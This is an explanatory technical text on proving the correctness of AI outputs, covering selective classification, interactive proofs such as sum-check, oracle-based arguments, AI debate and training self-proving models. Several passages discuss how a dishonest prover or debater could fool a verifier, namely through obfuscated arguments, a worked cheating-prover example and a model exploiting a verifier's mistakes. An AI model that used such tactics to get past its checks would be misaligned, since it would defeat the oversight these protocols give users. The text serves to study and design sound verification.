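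The range of possible thresholds shrinks with more examples. Suppose there are 99 past students. The learner abstains on a new student only if, among all 100, that student has the most hours of anyone who fails or the fewest hours of anyone who passes. At most two of the 100 fit that description, and each of the 100 is equally likely to be the new one, so the learner abstains on at most 2% of new students on average.

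*On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) studies this strategy for any class of rules. The learner keeps every rule in the class that fits all the examples, and answers only when all these rules agree. The paper calls the share of inputs the learner answers its coverage, and proves that no other learner that never errs can have higher coverage. In the exam example, a learner that answered "pass" for the student with 6 hours would be wrong if the true threshold were 6.5, which fits all the examples.

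Many practical systems abstain when a model's confidence score falls below a cut-off. El-Yaniv and Wiener point out that the best strategy doesn't use such a cut-off. A model can be very confident about an input even when another rule that fits the examples equally well would give the opposite answer.

### When the true rule is outside the class

The answer is certain only if the true rule is in the class. If a student studies for 8 hours and fails because of an illness, the learner's "pass" is wrong, and the user gets no warning. The examples reveal the problem only if they contradict every threshold, for example when someone who studied for 8 hours failed and someone who studied for 5 passed.

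This assumption is also why the impossibility theorem for prediction sets doesn't apply, since a class of thresholds allows no exceptions at unseen inputs. Veronica's check relies on a definition rather than an assumption of this kind, which could be false.

If no rule in the class is perfect, a learner that may abstain can aim to match the best rule in the class whenever it answers. This is a weaker aim because the best rule can be wrong.

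### How often must such a learner abstain?

For a finite class of N rules and m random examples, El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that with probability at least 1 − δ the coverage is at least

1 − (N ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m.

With 1,000 rules, this guarantees 90% coverage with 95% confidence after about 7,000 examples. An ordinary learner that never abstains needs only about 100 examples to reach an error rate of at most 10% with the same confidence, because the number of examples it needs grows with the logarithm of the number of rules.

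A better proof would not remove the gap. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 lottery tickets wins, and a class has one rule for each possible winner. A learner that has seen 500 losing tickets has ruled out 500 rules. If it answered "loses" for the remaining 500 tickets, it would be right about 499 of them. But any of them could be the winner, so a learner that must never err has to abstain on all 500. El-Yaniv and Wiener use a class like this to show that their bound is the best possible, up to a constant factor.

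With infinitely many rules, the learner may have to abstain on everything. In one example, the inputs are points on two arcs in the plane that bulge towards each other, and the true rule is a straight line that passes between them. An ordinary learner soon becomes accurate, because any line between the arcs classifies every point correctly. But however many examples the learner has seen, a new point on an arc sticks out slightly beyond the straight segments that join the neighbouring examples. Some line therefore fits all the examples but puts the new point on the wrong side. The learner can't rule this line out, so it abstains on every new point and its coverage is zero.

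But if the points come from a mixture of finitely many normal distributions, the coverage of straight-line rules approaches 100% as the number of examples grows. For each new point, the learner only has to check whether some line fits the examples with that point labelled "yes" and whether some line fits with it labelled "no", rather than go through infinitely many lines. If both are possible, it abstains.

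Under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can learn arbitrary logical formulas from examples alone. Rivest and Sloan avoid this obstacle by adding a teacher, who breaks a formula into small steps. Their example is the tax definition of a dependant, which the teacher builds up from simpler ideas such as "my child or my parent". Each step combines only two earlier facts with "and" or "or", so the learner can list every candidate that fits its examples. On a very unusual case, such as a young great-great-great-granddaughter whose parents and grandparents have all died, the program can abstain.

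A large neural network can represent so many functions that, for almost any new question, some parameter settings that fit all the training examples would give different answers. A learner that answered only when all such settings agreed would hardly ever answer.

### Robustness certificates and proofs of inference

Two other guarantees apply to single outputs, and people may mistake them for proofs of correctness. A robustness certificate shows that a model's output stays the same for every input within a certain distance of the one it received. Researchers developed these certificates mainly for image classifiers, because an attacker can often change the label by altering the pixels too slightly for anyone to notice.

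Randomized smoothing is one way to obtain a certificate. The system makes many copies of the image, adds random noise to each, and outputs the label that the model gives most often. If the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ and the top label has probability p > 1/2, the output is the same for every image within a distance σΦ⁻¹(p) of the original, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, this distance is about 1.16. Since the system estimates p from a sample, the certificate holds only with a stated confidence, such as 99.9%.

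Like self-correction, this method queries the model on random inputs and takes a majority vote. But no equation connects the labels of the noisy copies to the correct label of the original. The vote therefore only shows which label the model usually gives to similar images, so a model that labels every photo "cat" would get a certificate for any distance.

Stability can even be a fault. The greatest common divisor of 212 and 159 is 53, but for 213 and 159 it is 3, so a model that gave the same answer to both questions would get at least one wrong.

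A cryptographic proof of inference shows which model produced an output. The company running the model publishes a commitment, a short string that fixes the model's parameters without revealing them. With each answer, it sends a proof that running the model with these parameters on the user's input gives this output. If the model makes random choices, the proof also has to fix those. A customer who pays for a large model can use such proofs to check that the company hasn't switched to a cheaper one.

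Soundness here limits the chance of accepting an output y that differs from M(x), the model's own output on input x. Correctness would require y = F(x), where F is the ground truth. If the company's model answers 42 to Bob's question, the company can prove that it does, even if the right answer is 41.

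## For which tasks can such a verifier be built?

Some answers are easy to check without a proof. If Bob asked for the positive solution of x² − 40x − 84 = 0, he can put 42 into the equation and get 1,764 − 1,680 − 84 = 0. But if he asked how many ways there are to meet a long list of conditions, he cannot check 42 by substitution. Amit and colleagues treat the question of which ground truths allow a verifier as outside their scope. Complexity theorists, who study how much time, memory and communication problems require, have worked on that question since the 1980s.

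### Tasks with short certificates

The simplest case is the class NP, which contains the yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a certificate that a verifier can check in polynomial time. One example is whether three colours are enough to colour the vertices of a graph so that the two ends of each edge differ. A suitable colouring proves a "yes", and the verifier checks it by looking at each edge once. Another is whether a theorem has a proof of at most 1,000 lines in a formal language, because a computer can check the proof line by line. These verifiers make no random choices and have a soundness error of zero.

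A "no" can be much harder to prove. A graph with 100 vertices has 3^100, or about 5 × 10^47, possible three-colourings, so the prover can't check them all. With two colours, the prover could send an odd cycle as proof. With three, no known type of short certificate exists for every graph that can't be coloured, though nobody has proved that there isn't one.

Counting has the same difficulty. To prove that there are exactly 42 ways to meet a list of conditions, the prover can list 42 of them, but it must also show that there is no 43rd.

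### The sum-check protocol

Interaction makes it possible to prove such counts. The main tool is the sum-check protocol of Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan, in which a prover convinces a verifier of the value of a sum that may have too many terms for the verifier to add up.

A small example is the polynomial

g(x₁, x₂, x₃) = 2x₁³ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃.

The task is to add up its values over all eight ways of setting the three variables to 0 or 1. Three of the values are 0 and the others are 1, 2, 3, 2 and 4, so the sum is 12. The prover and verifier calculate modulo 101, so numbers wrap around at 101. The protocol has one round for each variable:

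1. The prover claims that the sum is 12. It leaves x₁ open, adds up g over the other two variables, and sends the result, 8X³ + 2X + 1. The verifier puts in 0 and 1 for X and gets 1 + 11 = 12, as claimed. It then picks a random number from 0 to 100, say 2, and puts it in for X, which gives 69.
2. The prover must now show that g(2, x₂, x₃) adds up to 69 over the remaining two variables. It sends 34 + X. The verifier checks that 34 + 35 = 69, picks 3, and gets 37.
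3. The prover must now show that g(2, 3, 0) + g(2, 3, 1) = 37. It sends 16 + 5X. The verifier checks that 16 + 21 = 37, picks 6, and gets 46.
4. The verifier calculates g(2, 3, 6) itself. This is 16 + 12 + 18 = 46, so it accepts.

Each round halves the number of terms in the sum, until only one value of g is left.

With three variables, this saves the verifier little work. With 60, the sum has about 10^18 terms, but the verifier needs only 60 rounds and one evaluation of g. The prover still does about as much work as calculating the sum.

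### Why a false sum fails

Suppose the prover claims the sum is 13. The values of its first polynomial at 0 and 1 must then add up to 13, so it can't send the honest polynomial, whose values add up to 12. It might send 8X³ + 3X + 1, since 1 + 12 = 13. At the challenge 2 this equals 71, but the true value is 69, so the prover has to defend another false sum. It can send 34 + 3X, which passes because 34 + 37 = 71. At the challenge 3 this equals 43. It can then send 16 + 11X, which passes because 16 + 27 = 43. At the challenge 6 this equals 82, but g(2, 3, 6) is 46, so the verifier rejects.

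The prover escapes detection only if a challenge is an input where its false polynomial agrees with the correct one. Two different polynomials of degree at most k agree on at most k inputs. The first message has degree at most 3, so at most 3 of the 101 possible challenges help the prover. The second and third messages have degree at most 1, so at most one challenge helps in each of those rounds. The chance of escaping detection is therefore at most (3 + 1 + 1)/101, or about 5%. The verifier must also reject any message of a higher degree, because such a polynomial could agree with the correct one at many more inputs.

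A clever prover can nearly reach this limit. In the first round it can add 37(X − 2)(X − 3)(X − 4) to the honest polynomial. Modulo 101, this raises the sum of the values at 0 and 1 from 12 to 13 but leaves the values at 2, 3 and 4 unchanged. If the challenge is 2, 3 or 4, the remaining claim is true and the prover can answer honestly from then on. If the prover knew in advance that the challenge would be 2, it could use this polynomial to pass every time, so the verifier must pick each challenge only after receiving the prover's message for that round.

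MIT's *SumCheck* (2026), the notes for a cryptography lecture, gives a general bound of md/|F| on the soundness error for m variables, each of degree at most d, where |F| is the number of values in the number system, here 101. The bound of 5/101 is slightly sharper because it uses the actual degree of each variable. With the prime 1,000,003 in place of 101, the bound falls to about 5 in a million, and with a prime near 2^128, to about 1.5 × 10^−38. The verifier needs longer numbers but no more rounds. The modulus should also be larger than the largest possible sum, since 12 and 113 are equal modulo 101.

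To use the protocol for counting, we write logical conditions as polynomials. With 1 for true and 0 for false, "x and y" becomes xy, "not x" becomes 1 − x, and "x or y" becomes x + y − xy. For example, "x or y, but not both" becomes (x + y − xy)(1 − xy), which is 1 when exactly one of the two is true and 0 otherwise. The polynomial for a list of conditions is the product of their polynomials, and its sum over all 0/1 values of the variables is the number of ways to meet every condition. A prover can use this to show that there are exactly 42 ways, or that there are none, which means the conditions contradict each other.

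### What interaction can prove in principle

Adi Shamir extended this method in 1990 to prove that IP = PSPACE. IP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which a polynomial-time verifier can check a "yes" by questioning a prover. PSPACE is the class of questions that a computer can answer using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, however long it takes.

PSPACE contains all of NP, the counting questions above, and many questions about games. For example, a computer can try every line of play in a board game of limited length to find out whether the first player can force a win. This may take a very long time, but the computer needs to remember only one line at a time. The theorem also covers tasks with longer outputs, because "is y the correct output for x?" is a yes-or-no question.

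The theorem also rules out single-prover interactive proofs for questions outside PSPACE, such as whether an arbitrary program will ever stop, which no algorithm can decide. If a question has such a proof, a computer with polynomial memory can answer it by going through the possible exchanges one at a time and working out the best possible prover's chance of success.

But a self-proving model needs an honest prover that can run in practice, and IP = PSPACE guarantees only that one exists. According to MIT, Shamir's prover needs at least about 2^(S log S) steps to prove the result of a computation that uses S units of memory. If S is 100, this is about 2^664 steps, even if the computation takes only a few thousand. Training could not teach a model to follow such a strategy in a reasonable time.

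### Proofs that a practical prover can give

Doubly-efficient proofs avoid this problem because their honest prover needs only polynomial time, while earlier provers needed impractical amounts of computing power. *Delegating Computation* (Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, 2017) shows how a weak computer can use these proofs to check work it has handed to a server.

Their protocol, first published in 2008, treats a computation as a circuit made of layers of simple operations, where each layer uses the results of the layer below. The prover starts with a claim about the output. Each value in a layer can be written as a sum over the values in the layer below, so the sum-check protocol turns a claim about one layer into a claim about the next one down. The last claim is about the input, and the verifier can check it without the prover's help.

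For a circuit with D layers and S operations, the protocol takes about D rounds and the verifier runs in time about n + D, where n is the input length. Both figures omit factors polynomial in log S. The circuit must also have a short description, or the verifier would take too long to read it.

The saving is large when a computation is wide and shallow. Multiplying two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices in the usual way takes a billion multiplications, but they can all happen at once, and about ten layers of additions then produce the result. The verifier does little more than read the matrices. If each of a billion steps depends on the one before it, the depth D is a billion and the verifier saves nothing.

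*Constant-Round Interactive Proofs for Delegating Computation* (Reingold, Rothblum and Rothblum, 2016) covers many computations of the second kind. Its proofs work for any computation that takes polynomial time and uses little memory compared with the length of its input, such as a program that makes many passes over a long file but stores little data. The verifier runs in almost linear time, and the number of rounds stays constant as the input grows. Keeping the number of rounds constant could help a learned prover, since each extra round is another chance to fail.

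### Soundness against every prover, or only against practical ones

The proofs above have statistical soundness. Arguments, which are sound only against polynomial-time provers, can be much shorter.

Joe Kilian's protocol from 1992 is an argument for any task in NP. It relies on a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string. Some files must share the same string, because there are more files than strings, but the hash function is collision-resistant if nobody can find two such files in a reasonable time. The protocol works as follows:

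1. The prover rewrites its certificate in a redundant form, in which a false claim would cause errors in many places.
2. It sends the verifier a hash of the rewritten certificate, which commits it to that text.
3. The verifier asks to see a few random places.
4. The prover reveals them, along with evidence that they match the hash.

A prover with unlimited power could wait for the questions in step 3, then write a different text that answers them and has the same hash. A practical prover can't do this if the hash function is collision-resistant, but nobody has proved that any hash function is collision-resistant.

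The amount of communication depends on the chosen level of security and hardly at all on the length of the certificate. ZKProof (2020), a group that works on standards for cryptographic proofs, explains that for tasks in NP, the sum-check protocol's messages are not much shorter than the certificate, but that researchers have combined the protocol with cryptographic commitments to get short arguments.

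A model that runs on real hardware is a practical prover, so computational soundness may be enough for its users. But the guarantee then depends on both the hash function and the mathematics of the task. If someone found a fast way to produce collisions, a wrong answer could pass. No such discovery would help anyone find Bézout coefficients for a wrong divisor.

### Tasks that depend on human judgement or a database

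All the proofs so far require a complete mathematical description of the computation. Chen and colleagues consider a language model that drafts a long legal contract, and a human who has to judge whether each passage is right. They model the human as an oracle, a function that a computation can query but whose workings nobody can see. A database or the web can also be an oracle.

The sum-check protocol fails here at its last step, where the verifier had to evaluate g at 2, 3 and 6, although the original sum used only 0s and 1s. That was easy because g has a formula. A lawyer can say whether clause 17 is lawful, but the lawyer's judgement has no formula, so nobody can evaluate it at a random number that doesn't stand for any clause.

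Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2025) proved in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM do not Exist* that no other protocol can solve this problem in general. ("Relativized" means that the protocol works for computations that use an oracle, and ROM stands for random oracle model, in which the oracle's answers are random.) No single-prover argument lets a verifier check all such computations with much less work than running them, even if the verifier can ask many rounds of questions and the prover has limited computing power.

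Suppose a contract of 10,000 clauses is acceptable only if a lawyer approves every one. The lawyer would reject one clause, but the prover reports that all are fine. If the lawyer's judgements on different clauses are unrelated, the other 9,999 give no information about the bad one. A verifier that has the lawyer check 100 random clauses finds it with a probability of 1%. For a probability of 99%, the lawyer has to check about 9,900.

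### When a few wrong answers don't matter

Chen and colleagues avoid this barrier by restricting the computation. They call a computation ε-robust if its output stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. For example, if 60% of reviewers like a product, changing 1% of their answers can't alter the conclusion that most of them like it, but it could if only 50.1% did. The definition requires robustness on every input, so the task would have to exclude inputs where opinion is almost evenly split.

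The simplest of their protocols is an argument:

1. The prover carries out the whole computation and commits, with a hash, to a list of all the questions to the oracle and their answers.
2. It uses Kilian's protocol to show that the computation accepts if the answers on the list are right.
3. The verifier picks 2/ε random entries, asks the prover to reveal them, and puts the same questions to the oracle.

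If ε is 1%, the verifier checks 200 entries. If more than 1% of the answers are false, the probability that all 200 checks miss them is at most 0.99^200, or about 13%. If at most 1% are false, robustness guarantees that the output is still right. Chen and colleagues state the soundness error as 1/2 for simplicity, so ten runs reduce it to about 1 in 1,000. Those runs take 2,000 oracle queries in total, whether the computation itself makes 10,000 queries or a billion.

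They also give proofs with statistical soundness, which can't rely on a hash. The verifier instead uses an interactive proof of proximity, which detects only inputs that are far from every correct one. If the claim is false, robustness means that the true list of answers is far from every list that would make the computation accept, so the proof of proximity will probably fail. The verifier has to read a few entries of the list, but only the prover has it. The verifier therefore asks the prover for those entries, puts their questions to the oracle again, and uses a doubly-efficient proof to check that the computation would really ask those questions.

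That last check is harder if some questions depend on earlier answers, because the prover could adjust its list as it goes. The protocol therefore sorts the questions into d levels, each depending only on answers from earlier levels. The prover must send a checksum of each level at the start, and the checksums are long enough that two different lists close to the same list can't share a checksum. The verifier then works backwards through the levels, using a separate proof of proximity for each.

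### When the oracle is a polynomial

The remaining protocol allows any computation but restricts the oracle, which must be a polynomial of low degree. One can turn any database into such a polynomial. If a database has entries 3, 5, 2 and 7 at positions 00, 01, 10 and 11, the polynomial 3 + 2y − x + 3xy gives the right entry at each position. It also has values elsewhere, such as 83 at x = 4 and y = 6.

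The prover commits to one polynomial, G, that encodes all the questions and another, F, that encodes all the answers. After showing that the computation accepts with these answers, it reveals the values of both polynomials at a random point u. The verifier then asks the oracle a single question to check that F(u) is the answer to G(u). If any answer is false, F and the oracle applied to G are different polynomials, so they agree at very few points, as in the sum-check protocol. With a billion questions, an oracle of degree 1,000 and a field of 2^128 values, the probability that they agree at a random point is at most about 3 × 10^−27.

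This requires an oracle that can return values at points such as (4, 6), which aren't positions in the original database. An ordinary search engine can't do that. A database operator could, but the value at such a point normally depends on every entry, so answering the verifier's one question may take a lot of computation.

The table gives the bounds for all four protocols, where the computation has depth D and makes ℓ queries to the oracle, and the input has length n. The first two protocols have soundness error 2^−σ. The bounds omit the length of each query, the security level of the hash, and logarithmic factors, though the number of rounds in the last row includes logarithmic factors.

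| Condition | Sound against | Questions to the oracle | Rounds | Verifier's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε-robust, questions fixed in advance | every prover | σ/ε | D | σ(εℓD + 1/ε + n) |
| ε-robust, questions in d levels | every prover | σd/ε | dD | σd(εℓD + 1/ε + n) |
| ε-robust | polynomial-time provers | 1/ε | constant | 1/ε + n |
| Oracle of low degree | polynomial-time provers | 1 | log n | n |

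### How many tasks are robust?

Chen and colleagues argue that robustness is a natural condition for human judgement, because people make mistakes and a result that depends on every answer wouldn't mean much. They suggest making a task robust by asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer.

But repeating the judgements doesn't help with the contract. If three lawyers judge each of 10,000 clauses, there are 30,000 answers, and changing two of them can still reverse the verdict on one clause, and therefore on the whole contract. With more lawyers per clause, the fraction that must change approaches 1 in 20,000, so 1/ε is about 20,000 and the verifier would need more answers than there are clauses. Repetition makes each judgement more reliable, but the contract still depends on every clause. A robust version of the task would have to tolerate some bad clauses, but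 a single bad clause can be ruinous.

Nobody has yet measured how many realistic tasks meet the condition. Chen and colleagues list this as future work, along with testing whether the protocols are efficient in practice and formalizing how redundancy could make tasks robust.

Another way around the barrier is to have the oracle sign its answers. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) gives the example of an AI system that decides from an employee's medical records whether the employee is fit to work at heights. The employer wants to check the decision without seeing the records. The paper proves that no protocol can provide this privacy for every computation with an ordinary oracle. A protocol can provide it if the oracle, here a physician, digitally signs each judgement, because the prover can then show that it has genuine answers without revealing them.

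Signatures also make verification fast for every computation with an oracle, robust or not, as long as collision-resistant hash functions exist. The verifier has to trust the signer to sign only genuine answers and keep the signing key secret. The signer also has to answer every oracle query, so a lawyer would still have to read all 10,000 clauses of the contract. In the robust protocols, a model could predict the lawyer's answers and the lawyer would only have to judge the sample, though a single wrong prediction in the sample would cause a rejection.

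### Debate between two provers

A second prover can make the contract easy to check. Suppose one model claims that a lawyer would approve all 10,000 clauses, and a second flags clause 6,204 as unlawful. The verifier then has the lawyer review only that clause. The first model wins if the lawyer approves it, and otherwise the contract fails.

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this method, called debate, in 2018. For a longer computation, the first model can record every step, and its opponent points to the first wrong one. The verifier checks only that step, which takes at most one question to the oracle. Chen and colleagues explain that two debaters with unlimited computing power can settle every question in PSPACE, as a single prover can, but debate still works when the computation has an oracle. In a later version by Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras,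 the debaters need only polynomial time.

This works only if one of the two models is honest, as in refereed learning. Soundness then holds only against a prover whose opponent finds and reports its mistakes, rather than against every prover. Chen and colleagues doubt that this is realistic, because the models need the right incentives and equal abilities, and one must be truthful. Irving, Christiano and Amodei themselves noted that the last condition depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, which may not be true of every task.

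A dishonest debater may also make an argument whose flaw is very hard to find. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and Chiesa and colleagues cite a newer form of debate designed to address it. Two models with similar training could also make the same mistake about clause 6,204, and then neither would mention it.

Debate and the single-prover protocols therefore suit different tasks. Debate easily settles a dispute over a single bad clause if the opponent is good enough to find it, while a random sample would probably miss it. For a robust task, random sampling gives a guarantee that doesn't depend on any opponent. All these methods treat the oracle's answers as correct by definition, which is a strong assumption when the oracle is a fallible person.

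### Tasks without a specification

Even with an oracle, someone has to write down which questions to ask and how the answers determine the result. Chen and colleagues leave open how to verify a task when nobody can give such a description. They point out that this includes training an AI to do something people can't do themselves.

For the contract, the instruction might be to ask a lawyer about each clause and accept if the lawyer approves them all. But a client may want to know whether the contract will serve their interests over the next ten years, and no agreed list of questions settles that. Without such a list, there is no ground truth F. Soundness limits the chance of accepting an output y ≠ F(x), so it is undefined here, and nobody can prove that a verifier is sound.

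One could define the correct answer as whatever a particular expert says about the whole contract. That gives a ground truth, but the only way to check an answer is to ask the expert, so the proof saves nothing. The expert might also give a different answer the next day, in which case the oracle isn't the fixed function that the protocols require.

The alternative is to verify narrower properties. For example, a program can check that a contract defines every term it uses and that its payments add up to the agreed total. This check can have a soundness error of zero, but only for those two properties.

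## How often do models manage to prove their answers?

Training can raise or lower a model's verifiability, but it can't weaken the verifier's soundness, because the soundness bound covers every prover, including any trained model. If training goes badly, the verifier rejects more answers.

This works because the verifier is not trained. Zhang and colleagues contrast self-proving models with prover–verifier games, in which a model learns to write answers that a weaker verifier, usually a second learned model, can check. Such training can also make answers easier for people to check, but a learned verifier has no proof of soundness.

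### Imitating accepted transcripts

Amit and colleagues propose two training methods, Transcript Learning and Reinforcement Learning from Verifier Feedback. In both, the verifier outputs only "accept" or "reject" at the end of an exchange. The verifier can be any efficient program, so the training algorithm can't calculate how a small change in the model's parameters would affect the verdict. But it can calculate how the change would affect the probability of each token the model writes, and both methods use these probabilities.

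Transcript Learning needs a collection of transcripts that the verifier has accepted. For the input (212, 159), the transcript could consist of the answer 53 and the Bézout coefficients 1 and −1. Training repeats four steps:

1. Draw an input from the input distribution and take an accepted transcript for it.
2. For each token that the prover wrote, calculate the probability α that the model would write the same token after everything that came before.
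3. For each of these tokens, calculate the gradient d of log α, which is the direction in which a change of parameters raises log α fastest.
4. Update the parameters θ, with a small learning rate η:

θ ← θ + η × (α₁ × α₂ × … × αₙ) × (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ)

The product of the α's is the probability that the model would write the whole transcript. It can be low even if each α is high. In Amit and colleagues' experiments, each of the three numbers 53, 1 and −1 takes three tokens: a sign, a digit and an end marker. If the model gives each of these nine tokens a probability of 90%, it writes the whole transcript only 39% of the time.

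On average, the update follows the gradient of the agreement A(θ), which is the probability that the model's transcript matches the one in the collection, given the same questions from the verifier. The verifier accepts any exact copy of an accepted transcript, so agreement is a lower bound on verifiability, and training raises that bound.

A model can convince the verifier far more often than it matches the collected transcripts. For example, a model that sends 4 and −5 for the inputs 212 and 159 convinces the verifier but doesn't match a transcript that contains 1 and −1. If the collection contained two different certificates for every input, equally often, agreement could not exceed 50%, even for a model that proved every answer.

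### Where the transcripts come from

If the honest prover is a practical program, the developers can run it on as many inputs as they like. Doubly-efficient proofs always have such a prover.

For other tasks, developers can sometimes start with the proof and construct a problem to fit it. For example, setting up a Diffie–Hellman key exchange, which lets two people agree on a secret over a public channel, may require a prime p and the prime factors of p − 1. Factoring p − 1 is slow if p is large, but developers can choose the factors first, multiply them, add 1 and test whether the result is prime. The factors 2, 3 and 7 give 2 × 3 × 7 + 1 = 43, which is prime. With large factors, a few attempts usually produce a prime and its certificate, and a model can train on many such pairs.

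Amit and colleagues warn that problems made this way reflect the method that produced them. A model may learn that method's patterns and then fail on problems from other sources.

### Reinforcing the model's own successes

Reinforcement Learning from Verifier Feedback needs no collection of transcripts. The training algorithm runs the verifier's code to question the model about its own answer, and updates the parameters only if the verifier accepts:

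θ ← θ + η × (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ)

Here the d's belong to the tokens the model wrote. The average update follows the gradient of verifiability itself, so any valid proof counts, including 4 and −5. The formula doesn't need the product of the α's because the model generates the transcripts, so likely ones already appear more often.

The drawback of reinforcement is that a model learns nothing if it never convinces the verifier. If it succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, 999 attempts are wasted for each update. The verifier also doesn't show which step of a failed proof was wrong. Amit and colleagues therefore suggest using Transcript Learning until the model succeeds reasonably often, then switching to reinforcement.

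### When does Transcript Learning provably work?

Amit and colleagues prove a convergence theorem for Transcript Learning under four conditions:

- Agreement A(θ) is a concave function of the parameters.
- Some parameter vector of length less than B_Norm has an agreement of at least 1 − ε/2.
- The gradient d for a single token is never longer than B_Lip.
- The prover sends at most C tokens in a transcript.

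With a suitable learning rate, the expected verifiability after N updates is then at least 1 − ε, if

N ≥ 4C²B²_Norm B²_Lip / ε².

The expectation is over the random inputs and transcripts in training, and the final model uses the average of the parameters from all the updates.

The proof treats training as stochastic gradient ascent on A(θ). Before multiplying by the learning rate, no update is longer than C × B_Lip, because each update adds up at most C gradients and multiplies the sum by a probability. By a standard theorem for concave functions, the result's value of A is, on average, at most C × B_Norm × B_Lip / √N below the value at the best point. With N as above, this gap is ε/2. The value at the best point may itself be up to ε/2 below 1, so the result's average value is at least 1 − ε.

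Under the formula, shorter proofs require fewer transcripts. If B_Norm and B_Lip were both 1, a target of 90% would require 32,400 transcripts for a nine-token proof and 3.24 million for a 90-token proof. Halving the permitted failure rate ε quadruples the number of transcripts required.

Neural networks don't meet the first condition, concavity. A function is concave if its graph never dips below the straight line between any two of its points, so an optimizer moving uphill can't get stuck on a lower peak. Swapping two internal units of a well-trained network, together with their connections, changes its parameters but not its behavior. Concavity would require the average of the two parameter settings to perform at least as well, but averaging makes the two units identical and may make the network perform much worse.

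Agreement can't be concave over all possible parameters unless it is constant, because a concave function that slopes down in some direction eventually falls below zero, which a probability can't do. The theorem is therefore informative only if agreement is concave within a bounded region and training stays there. Amit and colleagues present the theorem as a simplified case that shows how proof length affects training. They leave the convergence of the reinforcement method to future work.

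### The greatest-common-divisor experiment

Amit and colleagues tested both methods on a very small language model with 6.3 million parameters. They trained it from scratch solely to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers up to 10,000 and prove the answer with Bézout coefficients, then tested it on 1,000 new pairs. A conventional program solves this task perfectly, so the experiment was an early test of the training methods rather than a useful application.

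| Training | Accuracy | Verifiability | Right but unproved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – | – |
| Transcripts | 98.8% | 60.3% | 38.5% |
| Transcripts, then reinforcement | 98.9% | 78.3% | 20.6% |
| Transcripts with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% | 2.6% |

The model trained on plain transcripts nearly always gave the right answer but often failed to prove it. About 97% of the answers that the verifier rejected were right.

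The last model did much better because its training transcripts also contained steps of the extended Euclidean algorithm. For 46 and 39, the remainders are 7, 4, 3 and 1, and the final coefficients are −11 and 13, since −11 × 46 + 13 × 39 = 1. The model writes its answer, then some of the algorithm's steps, then the coefficients. A simple program removes the steps before the proof goes to the verifier, so the verifier's check and its soundness stay the same.

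This model proved 96.0% of its answers. Another 2.6% were right but unproved, and the remaining 1.4% were wrong. The verifier rejected all the wrong answers, so a user who accepted only proved answers would avoid these errors but lose the 2.6% that were right but unproved. Accuracy alone, at 98.6%, would not show the user which answers were wrong.

The training transcripts included only a fixed number of steps, and some pairs need more. Amit and colleagues calculated how many pairs a model could prove if it succeeded only when that number was enough. Every model they trained with intermediate steps proved more pairs than that, so the models were doing more than carrying out the steps they had seen.

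The base in which the model writes numbers had a smaller effect. The main experiments used base 210 (2 × 3 × 5 × 7) because earlier research had found that small language models learn greatest common divisors more easily in a base with many prime factors. In tests of 68 bases, having more prime factors also improved verifiability, but only by a few percentage points.

The benefit of reinforcement is less certain. Amit and colleagues describe a single reinforcement run but give three starting points for it: 60.3% in the table of results, 40% in the text and 48% in a figure. The improvement could be from about 18 to 39 percentage points. The run took more than a month on one graphics processor, whereas a run with intermediate steps took about 75 minutes.

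### Is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards the same method?

In November 2024, Lambert and colleagues introduced reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) to train Tülu 3, a family of open language models. Developers have since used it widely, including for medical reasoning and robotics. Amit and colleagues say that RLVR implements their reinforcement method and adds a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

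This is a fair description of the training rule, since in both cases a program judges the model's output and the algorithm reinforces the outputs that pass. But the programs can be very different. For mathematics questions, the program usually compares the model's final answer with a stored correct answer. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026) uses this kind of reward even though its setup includes a learned verifier. The verifier comments on each attempt, and the reward depends on whether the last attempt matches the stored answer.

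Comparing a model's answer with a stored answer is reliable if the stored answer is right, but it works only for questions that somebody has already answered. Bob's question has no stored answer to compare with 42. The model also doesn't practice writing proofs, because training doesn't require them. This kind of RLVR can improve a model's accuracy, but the user has no verifier once training is over.

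Other rewards come from checks that the user can still run after training. For example, if an instruction limits a reply to 100 words, a program can count the words in any new reply, but it can't tell whether the reply is true. In formal mathematics, the check can cover the whole task. *Leanabell-Prover-V2* (2025) describes a model trained with Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. During training, the model could send a proof to Lean and correct it after seeing the errors, and it soon did so on almost every problem. The user can check proofs of new theorems with Lean in the same way.

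Paradise, one of the inventors of self-proving models, acknowledges that the verifiers in this line of work "have rarely been provably sound". The lecture leaves open whether the result could still be useful if a verifier is sound only on average, or whether the model could learn to exploit the verifier's mistakes.

### Training models to write verified code

Programs offer a larger test of these training methods. In the language Dafny, a programmer writes a specification alongside the code, such as a requirement that a search function return the first position at which a number appears. The verifier then tries to prove that the code meets the specification on every input. It usually needs annotations such as loop invariants, which are facts that stay true each time the program goes round a loop.

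In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters on two tasks from DafnyBench, a collection of human-written Dafny programs. In one task, the model received correct code and had to write the annotations. In the other, it received only the specification and had to write both the code and the annotations. The table shows how often the verifier accepted the result on programs the model hadn't trained on.

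| Training | Annotations only | Code and annotations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 66.1% |
| Imitating reference proofs | 60.9% | 53.2% |
| Reward for complete proofs only | 75.2% | 71.0% |
| Reward for partial progress | 76.7% | 93.5% |

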